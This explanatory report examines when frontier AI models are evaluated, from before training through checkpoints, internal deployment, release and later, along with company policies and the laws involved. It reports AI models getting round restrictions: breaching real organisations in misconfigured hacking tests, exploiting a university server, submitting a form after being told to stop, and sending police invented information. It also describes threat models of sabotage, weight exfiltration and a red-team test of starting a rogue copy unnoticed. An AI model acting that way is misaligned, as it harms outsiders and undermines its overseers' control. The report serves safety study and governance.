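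A safety case made before training has to argue mainly that the model will be unable to cause harm, because nobody can yet examine what it is inclined to do. The case is therefore only as good as the forecast of the model's capabilities. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not give confident predictions, so it had used rough ones. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

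Even with a poor forecast of a model's capabilities, the best time to prepare security is before training, when there are no weights to steal and the developer has not yet spent the training budget. The main drawback is delay, which affects everything the company planned to do with the model.

Anthropic accepted such a delay in November 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, it postponed the start of pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that the company had moved dozens of employees to this work and would move more than 100 others. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that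 developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic's stock market filing in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. The newsletter accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a filing carries legal risk. The delay is some evidence that a leading company can tolerate waiting before it trains a model. But Anthropic did not say that a failed evaluation had caused the delay, so it is not an example of Barnes's rule.

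Anthropic's formal commitment at this stage has become weaker. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says Anthropic can't commit to those recommendations by itself. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. GovAI, an AI governance research group, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the safety goals Anthropic now publishes are not hard commitments either.

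OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should have to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. This would help with the forecasting problem, because the evidence could include tests of the unfinished model.

### At checkpoints during training

A developer can copy an unfinished model and test the copy while training continues. If each test comes after a fixed multiple of compute, the gaps between tests get longer as training goes on. Suppose a run lasts 100 days and uses the same amount of compute every day. If the developer tests after each fourfold increase in compute, counting back from the end, the last three tests fall on about days 6, 25 and 100. The model then goes 75 days without a test while it becomes more capable. Testing at every doubling adds a test on day 50.

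The tests also take time. If the evaluation of the day-25 checkpoint takes four weeks, the results arrive on day 53, when the model has had more than twice as much training. Running a short automatic test often, and a full evaluation when the score jumps, would probably work better than running a few long evaluations.

Tests on checkpoints can also underestimate the finished model. A checkpoint hasn't had the later training that makes a model follow instructions and use tools, so it may fail at tasks the finished model can do. Early GPT-4, for example, failed at a few of ARC's tasks that the finished model could do. Evaluators who want a realistic result have to give each checkpoint some of this training, which makes testing more expensive.

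Testing during training lets the developer stop before the model becomes more capable, and catch bad behaviour that training is producing. For example, if reinforcement learning rewards a model for working around a restriction, the model will learn to do so. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic was removing or repairing training tasks with this flaw, and reviewing records of its models' behaviour during training. A test just before release could also reveal the behaviour, but the developer would then have to train it out.

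### Before the company uses the model

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argues that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. It describes how an AI agent inside the company that built it could sabotage AI research, copy its weights to outside computers, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training, too early for a test before release to catch it. METR compares AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where researchers have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the product. It adds that a company developing a model in secret exposes the public to a risk they don't know about and haven't agreed to.

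Parts of this argument are still hypothetical, since no model is publicly known to have escaped with its weights. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on an unreleased model, which shows that a model can harm outsiders before its release.

A developer can test its own defences as well as the model. In *Landmark new METR report*, an episode he recorded in May 2026, Wiblin describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, pretending to be an evil version of Claude and trying to work out how to start a rogue copy without anyone noticing. This exercise is useful before a company starts using a model internally, because a misbehaving model would attack the company's own systems first. But the result depends on the tester's ingenuity, and a stronger model might think of something the tester didn't.

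Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a review process that takes place before internal deployment. Under its current policy, the company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public. This rule applies only to sabotage by a misaligned model and the automation of research. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that judgement, so its staff may have used the model for some time before the public learns of the danger. An internal model that is unusually good at designing pathogens would not trigger the rule unless it also raised one of those two risks.

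In November 2026, Anthropic added a waiting period. According to Tech Trenches, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, but it can use the model immediately for safety and security work. Amodei also wants American law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The newsletter points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research, and the two can be hard to distinguish. For example, a better method for training agents to find security flaws could count as either.

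A 14-day wait gives testers about ten working days, which is enough to run prepared tests but not to do much new work if the results are puzzling. A wait of 60 to 90 days gives them roughly 43 to 64. Waiting is a serious burden on the company because its researchers have to work without their best tool. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a critic's list of complaints, one of which is that Claude is now "leading" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. A developer that depends so heavily on its models loses a lot by waiting, but it also faces the greatest harm if it gives a dangerous model access to its code.

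### Isolation before early tests

Early testing requires a secure test environment. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during hacking evaluations it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the incidents began in April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

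In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, it later retreated from that letter. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real organisations, but not everything they did there. A developer also can't assume that its next set-up will be free of mistakes.

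The Tribune describes more cases found in a wider review. Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's scientific analysis tool, found a flaw in a script and used the flaw to run commands on the university's server. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after being told to stop before that step. In another run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, which a filter caught as spam. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the ones it had disclosed in July and September, and said they had done minimal harm. They are still informative because the tasks were not all about hacking, and a model may also look for a way round an obstacle in ordinary scientific work.

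Anthropic restricted live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It moved some public tests offline and dropped others. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company said in November it had paused many internet-connected evaluations and was monitoring the remaining web-search tests as they ran. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, so the test environment may be all that prevents the model from affecting the outside world.

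Isolating a model makes the test results less realistic. Tests on a closed network can't establish whether the model would fool a real employee or rent a real server, and building convincing substitutes takes months. Developers should run short tests on a closed network first, and allow more access only when the results and the monitoring justify it. A developer that can't isolate the model should become able to do so before testing begins.

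### Before release, and evaluators who stay

Before release, testers can examine the finished model, its safeguards and the tools that customers will get. They can still prevent public misuse, and for an open model this is their last chance to do so. The American government's review, which can last up to 30 days, also takes place at this stage.

External evaluators often get too little time to test a model before its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty tests and rerun them. But the developer has to provide staff to supervise the testing and may have to postpone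 the release.

If outsiders wait until release and test the public version, refusals and filters can hide what the model can do, and usage limits may prevent them from making enough attempts for a reliable result. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving outsiders basic access for a minor update and much deeper access, including to the model's internal workings, for a big jump in capability. GPT-4 was a big jump, but ARC had much less access to it than they suggest.

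An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for a long period, doesn't have to fit all the testing into the last week. Amodei proposed using embedded evaluators in September 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access like that of an employee. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR staff get roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see users' data, legal material or details of the models' architecture. METR will publish its findings, which Anthropic can't block, though it can have information in certain agreed categories redacted.

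Embedding outside researchers in a company has already produced information that testing a single finished model before release would have missed. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff. According to WPXI, the researchers estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they believed much of the increase came from the help of AI.

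Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the commitment excellent but thinks it has not entirely held up in practice, because the companies have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and annoying to provide. He also worries more broadly that testing before release, which the major developers already do, achieves little if nothing follows from a bad result. Embedded evaluators can notice a problem early and tell the public, but under the published arrangements they can't stop a training run or a release.

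### After release and between models

Testing has to continue after release because users build better tools and find better prompts. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, later testing can still prevent harm, since the developer can add filters or withdraw the model. For an open model, new results are mostly useful for helping defenders prepare and for warning anyone about to release a stronger model.

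The early company policies used fixed steps to decide when to test again. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training. METR's template, as described earlier, sets the step at fourfold, with a full evaluation at least every six months. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the number of months before it has grown by a factor *m* is

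$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

With compute growing fivefold a year, a fourfold step comes about every ten months. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and the steps come much faster:

| Step that requires a new test | Compute grows 5 times a year | Effective compute grows 15 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 3 months |
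| 4 times | 10 months | 6 months |
| 6 times | 13 months | 8 months |

So a developer who counts only raw compute and has no calendar rule could wait ten months between evaluations. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about sixfold in those ten months. Starting from 7 hours, the trigger in the earlier illustration, successor models would reach about 42 hours before the next evaluation was due, past the assumed danger threshold of 40. In six months the horizon would grow 2.8-fold, to about 20 hours. METR's two conditions coincide at a growth rate of fifteenfold, and with slower growth the six-month limit comes first.

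Rules that require testing at fixed intervals encourage hurried work. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers. The company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing evaluations. That was reasonable at the time, because a careless test can be worse than a late one. But if METR's estimate is right and progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, six months in 2026 cover about as much progress as a year did before.

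Companies now rely more on judgements about capability and less on a fixed multiple of compute. The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025. These policies change often, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

| Company | Which models it assesses | When it assesses again |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All public models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis for a significantly more capable release or within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier |
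| OpenAI | Frontier models meant for outside release, and agents that substantially extend the frontier, even if only its staff use them | When an update or a new way of offering the model makes the last assessment out of date |
| Google DeepMind | New frontier models before outside release, and large internal deployments once a model reaches certain levels of ability in AI research | When a later version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better |

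All three approaches can catch a model that became much more capable without much extra compute, which a rule based on a fourfold increase in compute would miss. But outsiders can't calculate when a test is due. Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly more capable", and it doesn't have to produce a Risk Report for each new model, but the report must at least cover any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

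Stelling and colleagues found the same reliance on company discretion when they scored 12 developers' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%, for an earlier version of its policy. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%. The scores measure written policies, and companies may do more than they write down. But a written interval gives outsiders something to check, so keeping one as a maximum alongside the newer rules would be useful.

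### What the law requires before a model is on the market

California's SB 53 covers AI developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers above the law's compute threshold must explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The state can therefore learn about a dangerous model before the public can use it. The law doesn't require a model to pass a test before staff start using it.

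A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can also write a framework that promises little. In the list that Mowshowitz quotes, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework to comply with the law, with no binding provisions on internal use. If he is right, the duty to publish a framework has done little to control what happens before release, though the summaries could still give officials a warning.

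The EU's AI Act has stronger duties to evaluate, but they depend on a developer placing a model on the European market. The Act generally leaves out research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Developers have to prepare their evaluations before selling a model in Europe, and under the EU's code of practice, they should also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. But a developer may have no duty under the Act to evaluate its strongest model if it keeps that model for its own research, even if it uses the model to help build the next one it sells.
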